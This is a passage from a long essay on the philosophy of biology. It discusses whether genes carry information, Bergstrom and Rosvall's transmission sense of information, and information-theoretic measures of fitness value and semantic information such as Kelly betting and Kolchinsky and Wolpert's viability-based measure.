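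Griffiths describes his examples only as candidate adaptations, and he has not shown that all of them qualify. But a single example that did qualify would refute the claim that genes alone carry this sort of information. It would not refute the more modest claim that genes carry it and most environmental causes do not. Kim Sterelny, Michael Dickison and Kelly Smith took roughly that position in 1996, when they proposed that genes and some non-genetic factors represent the outcomes for which selection favoured them.

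### How far the message reaches

Godfrey-Smith asks why genes should be about anything, when legs and hearts have selected functions and are not. He finds a good answer only in how proteins are made. The ribosome, which builds them, reads a sequence by a regular rule and joins amino acids in the corresponding order. Genes therefore code for amino acid sequences but not for long legs or shyness, though they help cause both.

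Griffiths (2017), in *Genetic, epigenetic and exogenetic information in development and evolution*, compares the genetic code to a system of map coordinates, which nobody could use to write literature. The networks through which genes regulate one another can be modelled as computations, but how well particular molecules fit together determines their operations. The networks do not take statements in the genetic code as input.

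Maynard Smith knew that the step from proteins to bodies was the hard one to explain. Around 1960 he had tried to measure the information in an adult's form by asking how many dots a picture would need before the pictures of identical twins began to differ. He later saw that the method fails, because a black circle takes as many dots as the *Mona Lisa* but can be produced by a short formula. He concluded that the genome is "a recipe, not a blueprint." He still held that DNA carries instructions for development, but admitted that biologists understood this sense of genetic information much less well than the coding of proteins.

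The philosopher Nicholas Shea has done most to explain what such instructions could be. *Inherited Representations are Read in Development* (Shea 2013) summarises a theory he first set out in 2007. Suppose a gene variant produces thicker fur and spreads because the climate is cold. Selection then creates a correlation between the variant and the cold, and this correlation helps explain why the variant is common. On Shea's theory, the variant contains both an instruction ("grow thick fur") and a description ("it is cold here"), which becomes false if the climate warms.

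Shea treats the whole episode of selection as the producer of the message, and the development of each individual as its consumer. He compares this to cable television, where one signal runs down the street and each house has its own decoder. Legs have no place in this arrangement. Shea also limits content to inheritance systems, whose evolved function is to pass traits down the generations. He argues that DNA qualifies because selection has improved its transmission. For instance, even single-celled organisms proofread and repair their DNA, so the machinery for doing this cannot have evolved only to protect the tissues of large bodies.

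This deals with parity by accepting a limited version of it. Methylation, human imitation and the ants' pheromones may pass the test if selection shaped them for transmission. The temperature of a crocodile's nest fails it, as does a variant that became common by chance, however large its effect on the body.

The weak point is identifying the sender and the reader. Godfrey-Smith calls it "adventurous" to treat all of development as a single reader, and in later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he finds a reader in the cell but no clear sender. Selection loosely resembles the sender in one of Lewis's signalling games, since a cold climate makes the fur variant more common, but it takes many generations, and an individual has access only to its own genes. Shea admits that the producer in his account is unintuitive. His theory does show that the pattern of sending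 and reading can apply to whole bodies, but only at a level of abstraction where "sender" no longer refers to any particular thing.

### Metaphor and fiction

Others doubt that there is any literal claim to defend. Sahotra Sarkar, whom Griffiths quotes with approval, called information in molecular biology "little more than a metaphor that masquerades as a theoretical concept." One of his examples is the "comma-free code," an ingenious but mistaken proposal that Francis Crick and colleagues published in 1957. It held that only some triplets have a meaning, which would allow a cell to find the start of each one without punctuation. Maynard Smith agrees that the coding analogy misled biologists here, but complains that Sarkar leaves out its successes. Thinking of DNA as a code also led Crick and others to discover in 1961 that cells read bases in threes from a fixed starting point, so that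 adding or deleting a single base garbles everything after it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arnon Levy regards talk of genetic information as a useful fiction, a metaphor so familiar that biologists barely notice it. It helps them understand how cells work by letting them picture one part sending a message to another. On this view, Sarkar is right that information is a metaphor but wrong to think that this makes it worthless. The question of what a gene's message really means would then have no answer, because the message is part of the fiction.

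Sterner (2014), in *The Practical Value of Biological Information for Research*, objects that such accounts rule out meaning in cells on conceptual grounds, when biologists could investigate whether it exists. The objection is fair, but for genes and whole-body traits, Levy's reading fits biologists' habits rather well. Godfrey-Smith notes that biologists often call the informational framework a crucial theoretical advance, then retreat to calling it a metaphor when pressed to say what the information is.

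### The new mutant

Even if selection gives genes a literal meaning, that meaning may explain less than biologists want it to. Griffiths drew this conclusion in a 2016 chapter by comparing an inherited gene variant with an identical new mutation.

Human milk drinking illustrates this. Most mammals lose the ability to digest lactose after weaning. A change to a single DNA base preserves the ability in adults, and selection made this change common in northern Europe after people took up dairying. Suppose the same change arises afresh in a child whose ancestors never kept cattle. That child and a European who inherited the change will both digest milk as adults, by the same chemical steps. On Maynard Smith's account, however, only the European's variant carries information about digesting milk, so the information makes no difference to how either of them develops. Stotz and Griffiths call such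 information "causally inert." They add that, on this account, every new trait would begin without any genetic information about it, although biologists usually suppose that evolution by selection depends on passing such information on.

Maynard Smith's own example of dwarfism leads to the same awkward result. Most people with achondroplasia have a new mutation, and there is no sign that selection ever favoured the variant for shortening limbs. In the sense he reserves for biology, the gene therefore carries no information about the short limbs it reliably causes.

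Shea once conceded that genetic representation does not help explain how development unfolds, but now thinks it explains part of the outcome. He contrasts two kinds of match between an animal and its surroundings. In late summer, brown bears in the Romanian mountains have purplish muzzles the colour of the local blueberries because the juice stains them. This match does the bears no good, so nothing more needs explaining. When a match is useful, we can also ask why the animal turned out to suit its environment. Dairy farmers' descendants can drink milk because selection matched their genes to a diet with milk in it, whereas someone who can drink it because of a new mutation is just lucky.

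Shea also argues that genes and the senses can be rival sources of information. Water fleas grow defensive armour when they detect chemical traces of predators. Suppose these traces are a correct guide in 80% of ponds, and both kinds of error are equally harmful. If 90% of ponds contain predators, a flea that always grows armour does better than one that relies on the traces. If only half do, the flea that relies on the traces does better. Shea thinks biologists can see this competition clearly only if they regard the genes as carrying information about the pond.

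The comparison seems to depend only on how well genes and traces match the ponds now, whatever selection did in the past. Griffiths accordingly defines "adaptive information" by dropping the history from Shea's theory. A cause of development carries adaptive information if it correlates with the environment and affects development in a way that improves fitness. Stotz and Griffiths compare adaptive information to a trait that is useful now, and Shea's inherited information to a trait that selection has already favoured for its usefulness. They seem right to give the two kinds different uses. Information grounded in past selection explains why a population has a gene, but a physiologist can ignore it when studying what the gene does in a particular body.

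### What the genes are for

Maynard Smith's proposal does yield specific purposes. One variant of the haemoglobin gene causes sickle-cell disease in people with two copies, but it became common in some populations because a single copy protects against malaria. Griffiths notes that, on this theory, the variant carries information about malaria resistance but none about sickle-cell disease, because the disease never helped it to spread. By the same reasoning, the variant's purpose is to protect against malaria.

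It doesn't follow that people with the variant exist for its sake. Maynard Smith explains the genome by its effect on the body, saying it has its sequence "because it generates an adapted organism." If this explanation gave either the genome or the organism a purpose, the genome would be a means of building organisms that survive, which is closer to the opposite of the claim that organisms exist to pass on genetic information. But the explanation doesn't fit every gene, since some spread by getting into more than their share of an animal's sperm.

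A gene's purpose does not come from carrying information either. Maynard Smith denies that enzymes carry information, yet selection has given them functions as definite as those of genes. The enzyme that breaks down lactose has that function whether or not anyone describes DNA as a code.

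## Bergstrom and Rosvall: DNA as a channel between generations

Maynard Smith gave up on Shannon's theory because diets carry correlational information just as genes do. Carl Bergstrom and Martin Rosvall, biologists at the University of Washington, thought this was too hasty. They complained that philosophers had taken one statistic from the theory, mutual information, and ignored the problem Shannon used it to solve, which is how an engineer should package a message so that it arrives intact without using too many resources.

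Bergstrom and Rosvall built this problem into their definition of the "transmission sense of information". An object conveys information if its function is to reduce, through its sequence, the uncertainty of an agent that observes it. The agent can be a cell or a person, and the function is an evolved one. Smoke reduces a forester's uncertainty about a fire, but that is not its function, so it conveys no information in this sense.

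The definition doesn't mention what a sequence means, and Bergstrom and Rosvall count this as an advantage. They cite a 1997 experiment in which Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and colleagues showed a fly a moving pattern and recorded the electrical pulses of a single nerve cell that responds to motion. The researchers measured the total entropy of the pulses, then replayed the same movement repeatedly and measured how much the response still varied, which gave the entropy due to noise. Subtracting the second figure from the first left about 80 bits per second. The researchers didn't need to know how the cell encodes movement, or even which aspects of movement it encodes, but they did have to decide which features of the pulses to count as symbols, as Nicholas Shea pointed out in a commentary. The subtraction also doesn't show that the cell is *for* carrying information, since the same procedure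 would yield a number of bits for a loose shutter banging in a wind tunnel.

### From parent to offspring

The parity disputes were mostly about how genes affect the body that contains them. Bergstrom and Rosvall look instead at the passage of genes from parent to offspring, which is what geneticists normally mean by "transmission." They treat the step from genes to body as decoding at the receiving end.

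Bergstrom and Rosvall argue that storage and transmission are mathematically the same process, so inheritance can be a channel even though it links two times rather than two places. Someone who burns music onto a compact disc can post it to a friend or keep it in a drawer, and the encoding is the same either way. Engineers use the same error-correcting codes for discs as for pictures sent back from deep space.

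They also argue that the structure of DNA shows what it is for. It packs a long sequence into a small space, is easy to copy, can be extended to hold any sequence, and is chemically stable. The six billion bits of a human genome would roughly fill a compact disc, yet they fit in a cell nucleus around a hundredth of a millimetre wide. The polymerase chain reaction, a standard laboratory technique, shows how easy copying is. A technician puts DNA in a tube with an enzyme and raw materials, then heats and cools the mixture repeatedly. Each cycle can double the DNA, so thirty cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion. Bergstrom and Rosvall compare this to putting a hard drive in a water bath and taking out millions of identical hard drives.

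The familiar weakness of this reverse engineering is that a thing can suit a use without having been selected for it. Ice floats, which keeps fish alive in frozen ponds, but selection did not make it float. Shea raises this doubt about DNA, which may have arisen by chance and happened to be good at inheritance. He therefore relies more on the proofreading and repair that selection has added since, which would give DNA the function of transmission whatever its origin.

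Shea also appeals to the genetic code, as do Bergstrom and Rosvall. Many single-base errors do little harm because the code matches similar triplets to the same amino acid or to a chemically similar one. For example, changing GAT to GAA replaces aspartic acid with glutamic acid, which behaves much like it. In 1998 Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst compared the code with random alternatives and reported that only about one in a million would limit the damage better.

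That is strong evidence of selection but weaker evidence about transmission between generations. Freeland and Hurst reached the figure by allowing for the mistakes that cells tend to make when they read a gene to build a protein. Those mistakes happen during decoding within one body, and the offspring do not inherit them. A code that reduces the harm from misreadings also reduces the harm from mutations, so selection could have favoured it for either reason. The code plays no part in copying DNA, because a cell can duplicate a sequence without translating it.

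Bergstrom and Rosvall use the code best when they explain why its arbitrariness matters. Samuel Morse could give the most common letters the shortest signals, a single dot for E and a single dash for T, because nothing about a letter dictates its signal. He could not have done this with pictures, since a picture of a horse has to look like a horse. Similarly, no fixed chemical link ties triplets to amino acids, so selection was free to find a code that limits harm. They use this point to answer Godfrey-Smith, who imagined a world of proteins that copy themselves directly. Life there might look much the same, but inheritance would be only as reliable as the chemistry of copying, because selection would have no code to improve.

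Shannon's theory describes what a good channel looks like, so biologists can check whether an inheritance system resembles one. Stotz and Griffiths, who defend the parity thesis, agree that DNA's way of encoding sequences has many features of a well-designed channel. But designers need to know what a channel is for before they can call it well designed.

### Selection in place of the observer

Sterelny and Griffiths had argued that what counts as the source and what as the channel depends on our interests. Bergstrom and Rosvall reply that it depends on natural selection. Like Maynard Smith, they start from the fact that selection can build only on differences that offspring inherit, which are mostly genetic. Genes are therefore the message in this process, regardless of our interests.

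Bergstrom and Rosvall also count chemical tags that parents pass on as such messages, because carrying information seems to be the tags' main function. Air temperature does not qualify, because parents do not transmit it. Cell membranes and birds' nests are intermediate cases, since offspring may inherit them, but they mainly do other jobs and can vary in far fewer ways than a DNA sequence. Bergstrom and Rosvall thus accept much of the parity thesis and reject only the claim that every cause of development has the same informational standing.

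The reply shows that the choice of source is not always arbitrary, at least when the question is how adaptations accumulate. A botanist who plants clones to study soil is asking a different question and is right to treat the soil as the source. But the reply does not come from information theory. Without the word "function", Bergstrom and Rosvall's definition would cover anything with an informative sequence, including the rings in a tree trunk. Adding the word excludes the rings without changing any probabilities.

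Their example from human genetics shows this. The variant that lets many European adults digest milk lies within a shared stretch of DNA nearly a million bases long. Parents' chromosomes exchange segments, which usually breaks up stretches this long over the generations, so the length of this one suggests that selection spread the variant recently. A geneticist can therefore learn about past selection by comparing many genomes, and the pattern that reveals it passes from one generation to the next. Bergstrom and Rosvall nevertheless deny that the pattern is information in the transmission sense, because its function is not to inform later populations, though one person's sequence does qualify because a cell reads it.

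The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2024 entry accordingly groups their account with hybrids that combine functions with correlational information. Mann's functional interpretation of Shannon belongs in the same group. Combining the two is a sensible way to use Shannon's theory, but a biologist first has to establish the function by studying evolution.

### A chain with two ends

Bergstrom and Rosvall also argue that Shannon's theory has a direction of its own, even though mutual information is symmetric. They rely on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Suppose that Peter observes something about the state of the world and sends a signal about it to Paul. Let W be the state of the world, X what Peter observes and Y the signal that Paul receives. If W affects Y only through X, then

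I(W;X) ≥ I(W;Y).

Paul cannot learn more about the world from the signal than Peter learned from the observation, because Peter cannot add information about the world by processing what he saw.

For example, suppose W is a fair coin flip that Peter misreads one time in ten, and the channel to Paul flips one in ten of his signals. X matches W 90% of the time, so it carries 0.53 bits of information about W. Y matches W if both steps go right (81% of the time) or both go wrong (1%), so it matches 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. Peter knows more about the coin than Paul does, as the theorem requires.

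But the theorem works equally well from the other end. Paul's signal is also heads half the time. Peter's observation matches it 90% of the time, and the coin matches it 82% of the time. For someone who already knows X, learning Y adds nothing about W, and learning W adds nothing about Y. The reversed chain Y→X→W therefore meets the theorem's condition too, and

I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;W),

where the values are again 0.53 and 0.32 bits. Peter's observation carries more information about what Paul heard than the coin does. In general, the theorem's condition is that the probabilities can be written as

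p(w,x,y) = p(x) p(w|x) p(y|x),

and this formula treats w and y alike. An analyst with a million records of the three values, but no labels, could work out that X is in the middle. Nothing in the records would show which end was the coin and which was the signal.

This is true of the theorem in general, as Sober and Steel's (2013) statement of it in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* makes clear. They write that the information between the two ends of a chain cannot be greater than the information between the first two links or between the last two. They are discussing how much we can learn about the past from the present, not Bergstrom and Rosvall's account. Geneticists also use the theorem without getting a direction from it. *ARACNE*, an algorithm for reconstructing networks of genes that regulate one another, compares the mutual information between genes and uses the theorem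 to discard indirect links. If gene 1 shares less information with gene 3 than either shares with gene 2, the algorithm removes the link between 1 and 3. The remaining links do not show which gene regulates the other.

Bergstrom and Rosvall get their direction from the story about Peter and Paul. They say Paul knows less than Peter about "what matters," meaning the state of the world. That is true, but the preference for W over Y comes from the people in the story. In heredity, the direction comes from parents producing offspring, a fact the inequality does not contain.

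The theorem does clarify where genetic information comes from. Let W be the climate, X a parent's genes and Y its offspring's genes. If the climate affected the offspring's genes only through the parent's, copying could never increase the information that genes carry about the climate, and mutations would gradually reduce it. Selection breaks this condition because the climate also affects which offspring survive. Bergstrom and Rosvall also attribute the gain to selection. A parent sends slightly different messages to its offspring, and selection removes some of them. Information builds up in the genomes that remain, and transmission preserves it.

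### The 2011 exchange

*Biology & Philosophy* published Bergstrom and Rosvall's article in 2011 with commentaries by Godfrey-Smith, Shea and the philosopher James Maclaurin, and a response. Maclaurin doubted that the transmission sense of information addresses what most people want to know. Sterner quotes his comparison of a genome to a university library. The catalogue and shelving show that someone designed the library to give readers information, but readers care about what the books say, which the cataloguing system does not affect.

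Bergstrom and Rosvall accepted that the catalogue is not the most interesting thing in a library, but argued that an anthropologist from Mars could use the Dewey Decimal system to recognise a library, even without learning much about humanity from it. So they treated their definition as a tool for detecting biological information, not a full account of what information is. They also revised the definition, replacing "sequence properties" with the broader "combinatorial properties." Sterner defends using the definition as a detector, arguing that Maclaurin assumes we can already read the books. Biologists who study signalling in bacteria are more like the Martian, and need a way to collect likely cases before they can settle whether any of them has a meaning.

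Shea's commentary argued that the transmission sense of information needs a semantic one. In his view, it makes sense to say that DNA transmits information down the generations only if DNA carries a message, and a message has content. This seems partly right. Accurate copying takes energy, so selection would not maintain it unless some of the sequences made a difference to the offspring. But a sequence could make a difference without having a meaning, as when a cell benefits from inheriting a sequence that specifies a useful enzyme, even if the sequence is not "about" anything.

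Godfrey-Smith's commentary concerned senders and receivers. He later concluded that genetic information has no clear sender, and he compares the genome to memory, which he treats as a message from an earlier self to a later one. That comparison fits the disc in the drawer, except that nobody recorded the genome. A parent cell copies a sequence that neither it nor its own parent composed, so "channel" fits inheritance better than "sender" does.

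Two years later, Stegmann (2013), in *On the 'transmission sense of information'*, examined the definition's two main parts. He found "uncertainty" unclear, since cells do not feel uncertain, and offered three ways to make it precise. On the first, the object's function is to share mutual information with the agent's response. This seems too broad because it would include snake venom, whose function is to affect prey and whose proteins work by virtue of their amino acid sequences. The second adds that the object must also share information with something else, as the fly's nerve pulses do with movement, but it makes the reduction of uncertainty little more than a metaphor. On the third, the object's function is to change the agent's estimate of how probable something is, an approach that is becoming more common in research on animal behaviour.

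Stegmann also objected to the function requirement, which he called "unnecessary and unduly restrictive" for a tool meant to find biological information everywhere. Starlings judge a feeding patch by watching how well their flockmates do. Suppose half of all patches are good, and a bird finds food quickly in 80% of good patches and 20% of poor ones. Seeing one flockmate find food quickly raises the chance that the patch is good from 50% to 80%. But the flockmate is eating, not signalling, so this is not information in the transmission sense.

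Sterner gives an example from inside the cell. In one common arrangement of three genes, the first switches on the second, and the third starts work only when both are active. If the first gene responds to a sugar and the third makes the enzymes that digest it, a brief trace of sugar will disappear before the second gene is active, and the cell will not waste energy on enzymes. The cell benefits from information about its food, although it is not the sugar's function to inform the cell.

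These cases show that the definition misses much of what biologists call information. They do not count against using it to answer the narrower question of which parts of living things exist to carry information. That question requires the restriction to functions, because the flockmate's meal and the sugar do not exist to inform anyone.

### The molecule and the organism

There is therefore a good case that DNA exists partly to transmit sequences, though most of the support comes from evolutionary biology. The function of a part need not be the function of the whole, so this doesn't show that organisms exist to transmit sequences too. For example, a ship's logbook is for recording the voyage, but that doesn't make keeping a log the purpose of the ship.

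Under Bergstrom and Rosvall's definition, a hen does not convey information, because her function is not to reduce an observer's uncertainty through the order of her parts. Some of her cells contain molecules that do have this function, while others, such as those in her gizzard, have the job of grinding grain. A supporter of the gene's-eye view could answer that the body is part of the transmission equipment, more like the post office than the ship, but the definition does not support this.

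Bergstrom and Rosvall's account of why parents transmit genes also points the other way. They write that transmission gives offspring information about "how to make a living," such as how to digest sugars and build cell walls. On this description, a bacterium passes on its DNA so that its descendants can feed themselves and keep their cells intact.

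## What information is worth to an organism that must survive

If organisms exist to pass on information, as some claim, survival is a means to that end. Two proposals reverse this and value information by how much it helps a lineage to grow or a single system to last. They answer an old complaint among biologists that Shannon's measures treat useful and useless facts alike. *The fitness value of information* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010) gives the example of sunrise on Mars, whose timing can supply as much information as the timing of sunrise on Earth but is useful to hardly any species here. Behavioural ecologists therefore mostly set mutual information aside and asked how much a cue improves an animal's prospects. Drawing on a result about gambling, Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues showed that the two measures give the same number in some circumstances.

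### A gambler with a private wire

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire while bookmakers are still taking bets. The teams are equally matched and every bet pays even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler bets everything on each game and doubles the money. Kelly measured growth as the base-two logarithm of the factor by which the capital multiplies per bet. Doubling is a growth rate of 1 bit per game, the same as the amount of information the wire carries.

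Suppose instead that the wire is wrong one time in five. Staking everything still gives the highest average winnings, but the average comes from a few lucky gamblers, and anyone who keeps betting this way will eventually lose everything. It is better to stake a fixed fraction f of the capital. Each win then multiplies the capital by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f, so the long-run growth rate is

G = q log2(1 + f) + p log2(1 − f),

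where q is the probability that the wire is right and p the probability that it is wrong. The best fraction is q − p, which here is 0.6. The capital multiplies by 1.6 on four bets in five and by 0.4 on the fifth, and G is about 0.28 bits. Kelly proved that this maximum always equals the mutual information between the wire and the results. The dark cloud in the first section supplied 0.28 bits about the afternoon's rain for the same reason, since it was also right four times in five.

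Kelly wanted to put a value on information without assigning a penalty to each kind of mistake, because such penalties depend on things outside the communication system. He did this by considering a gambler who reinvests his winnings. The logarithm appears because gains multiply from one bet to the next, regardless of how the gambler values money. If his wife allowed him to bet one dollar a week without reinvesting, his best policy would be to bet the whole dollar on the likelier winner every time, and the growth of his money would no longer be linked to the number of bits he receives.

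### Wet years and dry years

Population growth also compounds, since this year's seeds produce next year's. Desert annuals have one chance to reproduce after they germinate, and in many years there is too little rain. Some of each plant's seeds delay germination for a year or more, which biologists call bet-hedging. This wastes seeds, but it keeps one drought from ending the lineage.

In a simplified version, wet and dry years are equally likely, and each seed develops into a type suited to one or the other. A seed of the wrong type dies, and one of the right type leaves w seeds. If all the seeds were of one type, the first bad year would kill them all. Without a cue, the best policy is to produce half of each type, which multiplies the population by w/2 every year. With a perfect cue, all the seeds develop into the right type, and the population multiplies by w. The cue doubles the yearly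 growth factor, a gain of 1 bit. After ten years, the lineage with the cue will be 1,024 times as large as a rival without it.

If the cue is right 80% of the time, the best policy is for 80% of the seeds to follow it and 20% to go against it. The population multiplies by 0.8w in years when the cue is right and by 0.2w when it is wrong. Its long-run growth rate is

log2 w + 0.8 log2 0.8 + 0.2 log2 0.2 = log2 w − 0.72,

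compared with log2 w − 1 for a lineage with no cue. The gain is again 0.28 bits, or about 21% more growth a year. The number of seeds w has dropped out, so the gain is the same for a plant that leaves ten seeds and one that leaves a thousand.

Bergstrom and Lachmann (2005), in an earlier paper also called *The fitness value of information*, define the value of a cue as the largest loss of fitness that selection would favour in exchange for the ability to obtain it. By this definition, a lineage could give up as much as half its seeds for a perfect cue, and about 17.5% for the cue that is right 80% of the time. If sensing a cue uses up a larger share than this, lineages without the sensor will outgrow those with it. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* argues more generally that free information never lowers an organism's expected reproductive success, but real organisms must use resources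 to get information and may do better without it.

### When a bit is worth more or less than a bit

In most species, developing into the wrong type is a handicap rather than a death sentence. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues give an example with these numbers of offspring:

| | Wet-year type | Dry-year type |
|---|---|---|
| Wet year | 5 | 1 |
| Dry year | 1 | 3 |

If wet and dry years are equally likely and there is no cue, the best mixture is 62.5% wet-year types, and the population multiplies by 3.5 in wet years and 1.75 in dry ones. With a perfect cue, it multiplies by 5 and 3. The cue carries 1 bit about the year but raises the long-run growth rate by only about 0.65 bits. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues prove that the value of a cue shared by the whole population never exceeds the mutual information.

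Information can also have zero value. With the same table, if the chance of a wet year is above about 71%, every seed should develop as the wet-year type. A cue that moves this chance only between 80% and 95% carries information about the year, but it doesn't change how any seed should develop, so it adds nothing to growth. If the wet-year type also left more offspring in dry years, even the perfect cue would have no value. Bits measure how strongly the cue is associated with the year, but their value depends on how the plants can use them.

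The upper limit fails when individuals sense the environment separately. Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019) show in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* that such signals are always worth more, on average, than their mutual information. Suppose that mismatched seeds die, as before, but each seed now reads the year for itself and is right 80% of the time. Every year, the 80% that read it correctly survive and produce the whole next generation, so the population multiplies by 0.8w instead of w/2. That is a gain of 0.68 bits from a signal that carries only 0.28.

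Growth and information are more closely connected when the frequencies of each environment and each type of organism are fixed. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) proves that any increase in growth then goes with an increase in information, and that each further bit adds less growth than the one before. This can be true only of populations whose organisms tend to grow into the type that suits their environment. Seeds that always grew into the wrong type would all die within the year, even though their types carried a full bit of information about it.

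In this model, information about the weather is a means to leaving more descendants. Supporters of the original claim could point out that a faster-growing lineage also makes more copies of its genes, so the cue ends up helping to spread genetic information. But the model counts descendants rather than copies of genes, and its figures would be the same if the descendants inherited their habits by some route other than DNA.

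### Scrambling a bird's memory

Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a measure that did not rely on selection, so that it would apply to a single system with no ancestors, such as a protocell or a synthetic organism. They define semantic information as the part of a system's information about its environment that the system needs to go on existing. Philosophers use the term more broadly, for any information that is about something.

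The calculation starts with choices. The scientist divides the world into a system and its environment, picks a length of time, and gives a probability to each combination of starting states. Next comes a viability function, which measures how well the system is keeping itself in existence at the end of that time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy,

V = −H(X),

where X is the state of the system at the end. The reasoning, which goes back to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, is that living things occupy a tiny fraction of the states open to their matter. One estimate is that the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium can be arranged in about 2^46,000,000 times as many ways as would make a living *E. coli*. If the entropy is high, the probability is spread over so many states that little of it can fall on the living ones. Low entropy does not guarantee life, however, because the probability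 may be concentrated on the wrong states.

The value of information then comes from a thought experiment. A large number of birds have stored food in their own forests and remember where. Each bird is moved to a forest chosen at random. This leaves the birds and forests unchanged but removes the correlation between them, so the joint probabilities p(x,y) become p(x)p(y). A year later, many of the relocated birds have starved, and a decaying body can be in far more states than a live one. The value of the birds' information about their forests is the difference in viability between undisturbed and relocated birds.

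Information about its surroundings has almost no survival value for a rock, because a rock moved to a different field is no more likely to crumble within a year. It has very little for a hurricane, which would be in much the same condition an hour after being moved to a different patch of warm sea under similarly cool air. The value is negative for a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it.

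The last step finds how much of the information was necessary. The scientist destroys only parts of the correlation, by treating some states of the environment as if the system could not tell them apart. Semantic information is the smallest amount of mutual information that leaves viability unchanged. Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate this with a simulated agent in the middle of a row of five places, one of which contains food. The agent starts with a record of exactly where the food is, which is log2 5, or 2.32 bits. But it can eat from an adjacent place, so it makes no difference which of the middle three has the food. Merging these leaves three possibilities with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, which have an entropy of 1.37 bits. Merging any more would cause some agents to starve, so 1.37 of the 2.32 bits are semantic.

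In this simulation, scrambling all of the agents' information raises their entropy after five steps by about 22.1 bits. That figure measures the damage rather than an amount of information, and it is about 9.5 times the 2.32 bits the agents started with. The effect of missing information can be even more out of proportion to its amount. If a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places, acquiring the bit that identifies the right place takes a minimum of about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Without that bit, an animal with time to visit only one place will miss half a million joules on average.

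This measure has a direction because it concerns the survival of the system, not of the environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also think it allows for error whenever information has negative value, but that seems doubtful. The mutant bacterium detects the direction of food correctly and then responds wrongly. The content of a frog's signal would be a list of probabilities for what is in front of the frog, with any useless distinctions removed. A lead pellet would be one of the less likely items on the list, so, as with Skyrms's measure, a frog that snapped at one would not have received a false signal.

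### A forager with a faulty compass

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a more lifelike simulation. A forager moves at a constant speed across a square field containing about 1,000 items of food, which decay and reappear at random. It burns fuel steadily, refills a tenth of its tank with each item, and dies when the tank is empty. It can detect food at four times the distance it can reach. When the forager detects an item, it turns towards the food and keeps going until it collects something.

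Here viability is the forager's expected lifetime. Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the forager's information about the food by adding noise to its sensor, so that it set off in a random direction within a wedge centred on the food. The forager receives 1 bit at each sighting if the wedge is half of the full circle, and 1 more bit each time the wedge is halved. They ran 10,000 foragers at each of 200 levels of noise, all starting with half a tank.

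Making the sensor slightly worse had almost no effect on lifetimes until the noise reached a threshold, beyond which they fell steeply. Geometry explains where the threshold lies. When food is four times as far away as the forager can reach, a heading that is wrong by up to 14.5 degrees still takes the forager close enough to collect it. With R as the detection distance and r as the reach, the threshold is

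log2(π / arcsin(r/R)),

which is about 3.6 bits per sighting when r/R is one quarter. It does not depend on how fast the forager moves or burns fuel. It also stayed the same when Sowinski and colleagues had the forager move in different ways between sightings, such as at random or at widely varying speeds, although foragers that travelled in straight lines lived longest.

The value of information depends on how hard food is to find. A forager with a useless sensor still finds some food by luck, and if it moves fast enough, it collects fuel as fast as it burns it and is effectively immortal. Such a forager gains little from an accurate sensor, even though the threshold is unchanged.

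The figure of 3.6 bits also allows for a small loss of lifetime, since any noise in the forager's sense of direction makes its route slightly longer. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition is the least information that leaves viability *unchanged*. In this model that would be all of it, and a perfect sense of direction carries infinitely many bits. Sowinski and colleagues avoid this by using the point where lifetime rises fastest with each extra bit, which is close to the threshold. That is a reasonable way to apply the definition, but it departs from its wording.

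Researchers have since found similar thresholds in other simulations. *The Physics of Life*, a review by Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), reports one in Daisyworld, a model planet whose vegetation helps to regulate its climate, and others in networks of linked oscillators, where the thresholds depend on the pattern of links. The review also proposes laboratory experiments, including some with artificial cells that respond to chemical signals and one with a reactor in which self-copying molecules would be exposed to changing light.

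### Who decides what counts as surviving

Kolchinsky co-wrote all three papers, but they describe viability differently. The 2018 paper describes the viability function as "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system." Sowinski and colleagues call it "endogenously defined." Bartlett and colleagues write that it emerges from how an agent and its environment behave and is "not an externally imposed utility function," and they cite the 2018 paper in support.

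The statements are compatible if one separates the choice of a measure from the values it gives. A scientist decides whether viability means low entropy or a long expected lifetime. After that, how long the foragers last and which correlations make a difference are facts about the foragers and the field. Nobody awards the forager points for reaching food, as an economist might award a simulated trader points for profit. The 2025 review can fairly claim this, but not that nobody chose the measure. Its next sentence gives two possible definitions, resisting the drift towards equilibrium and avoiding a "death-like" state, and someone has to choose between them.

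Kolchinsky and Wolpert give two reasons why they think this choice is less arbitrary than assigning a goal. A viability function has to make sense for any physical system, and a system has to exist to achieve almost anything else. The second point is true, but it shows only that survival is useful for reaching most other goals. Parents, for example, have to be alive to raise their children, yet some will die to save them.

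They also suggest that scientists might one day derive the function from the dynamics, by finding the states in which a system tends to get stuck. Their simulated agent gets stuck when it starves, with only about a 10^−34 chance of leaving that state. But rocks also turn to sand and do not turn back. The dynamics would show that both changes are practically irreversible, not that either is a failure.

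### Function from self-maintenance

Some philosophers look for the standard in how living things are organised, without using any measure of information. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) attributes a function to a part if it belongs to a "closure", a set of parts that depend on one another for their continued existence. The heart's function is to pump blood because this keeps the body's other organs alive, and they in turn keep the heart alive.

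Mossio and colleagues present this as a way of combining the two older views. Like the selection account, it explains why the heart is there, but the reason it gives is that the body maintains the heart now, not that ancestors with good hearts left more descendants. Like the contribution view, it can identify a part's function without knowledge of the past, so Swampman's heart would have a function as soon as it was keeping Swampman alive. The part has to contribute to the upkeep of the system that maintains it, so investigators do not get to choose which capacity counts. A heart that pumps weakly is therefore doing badly by a standard that comes from the body.

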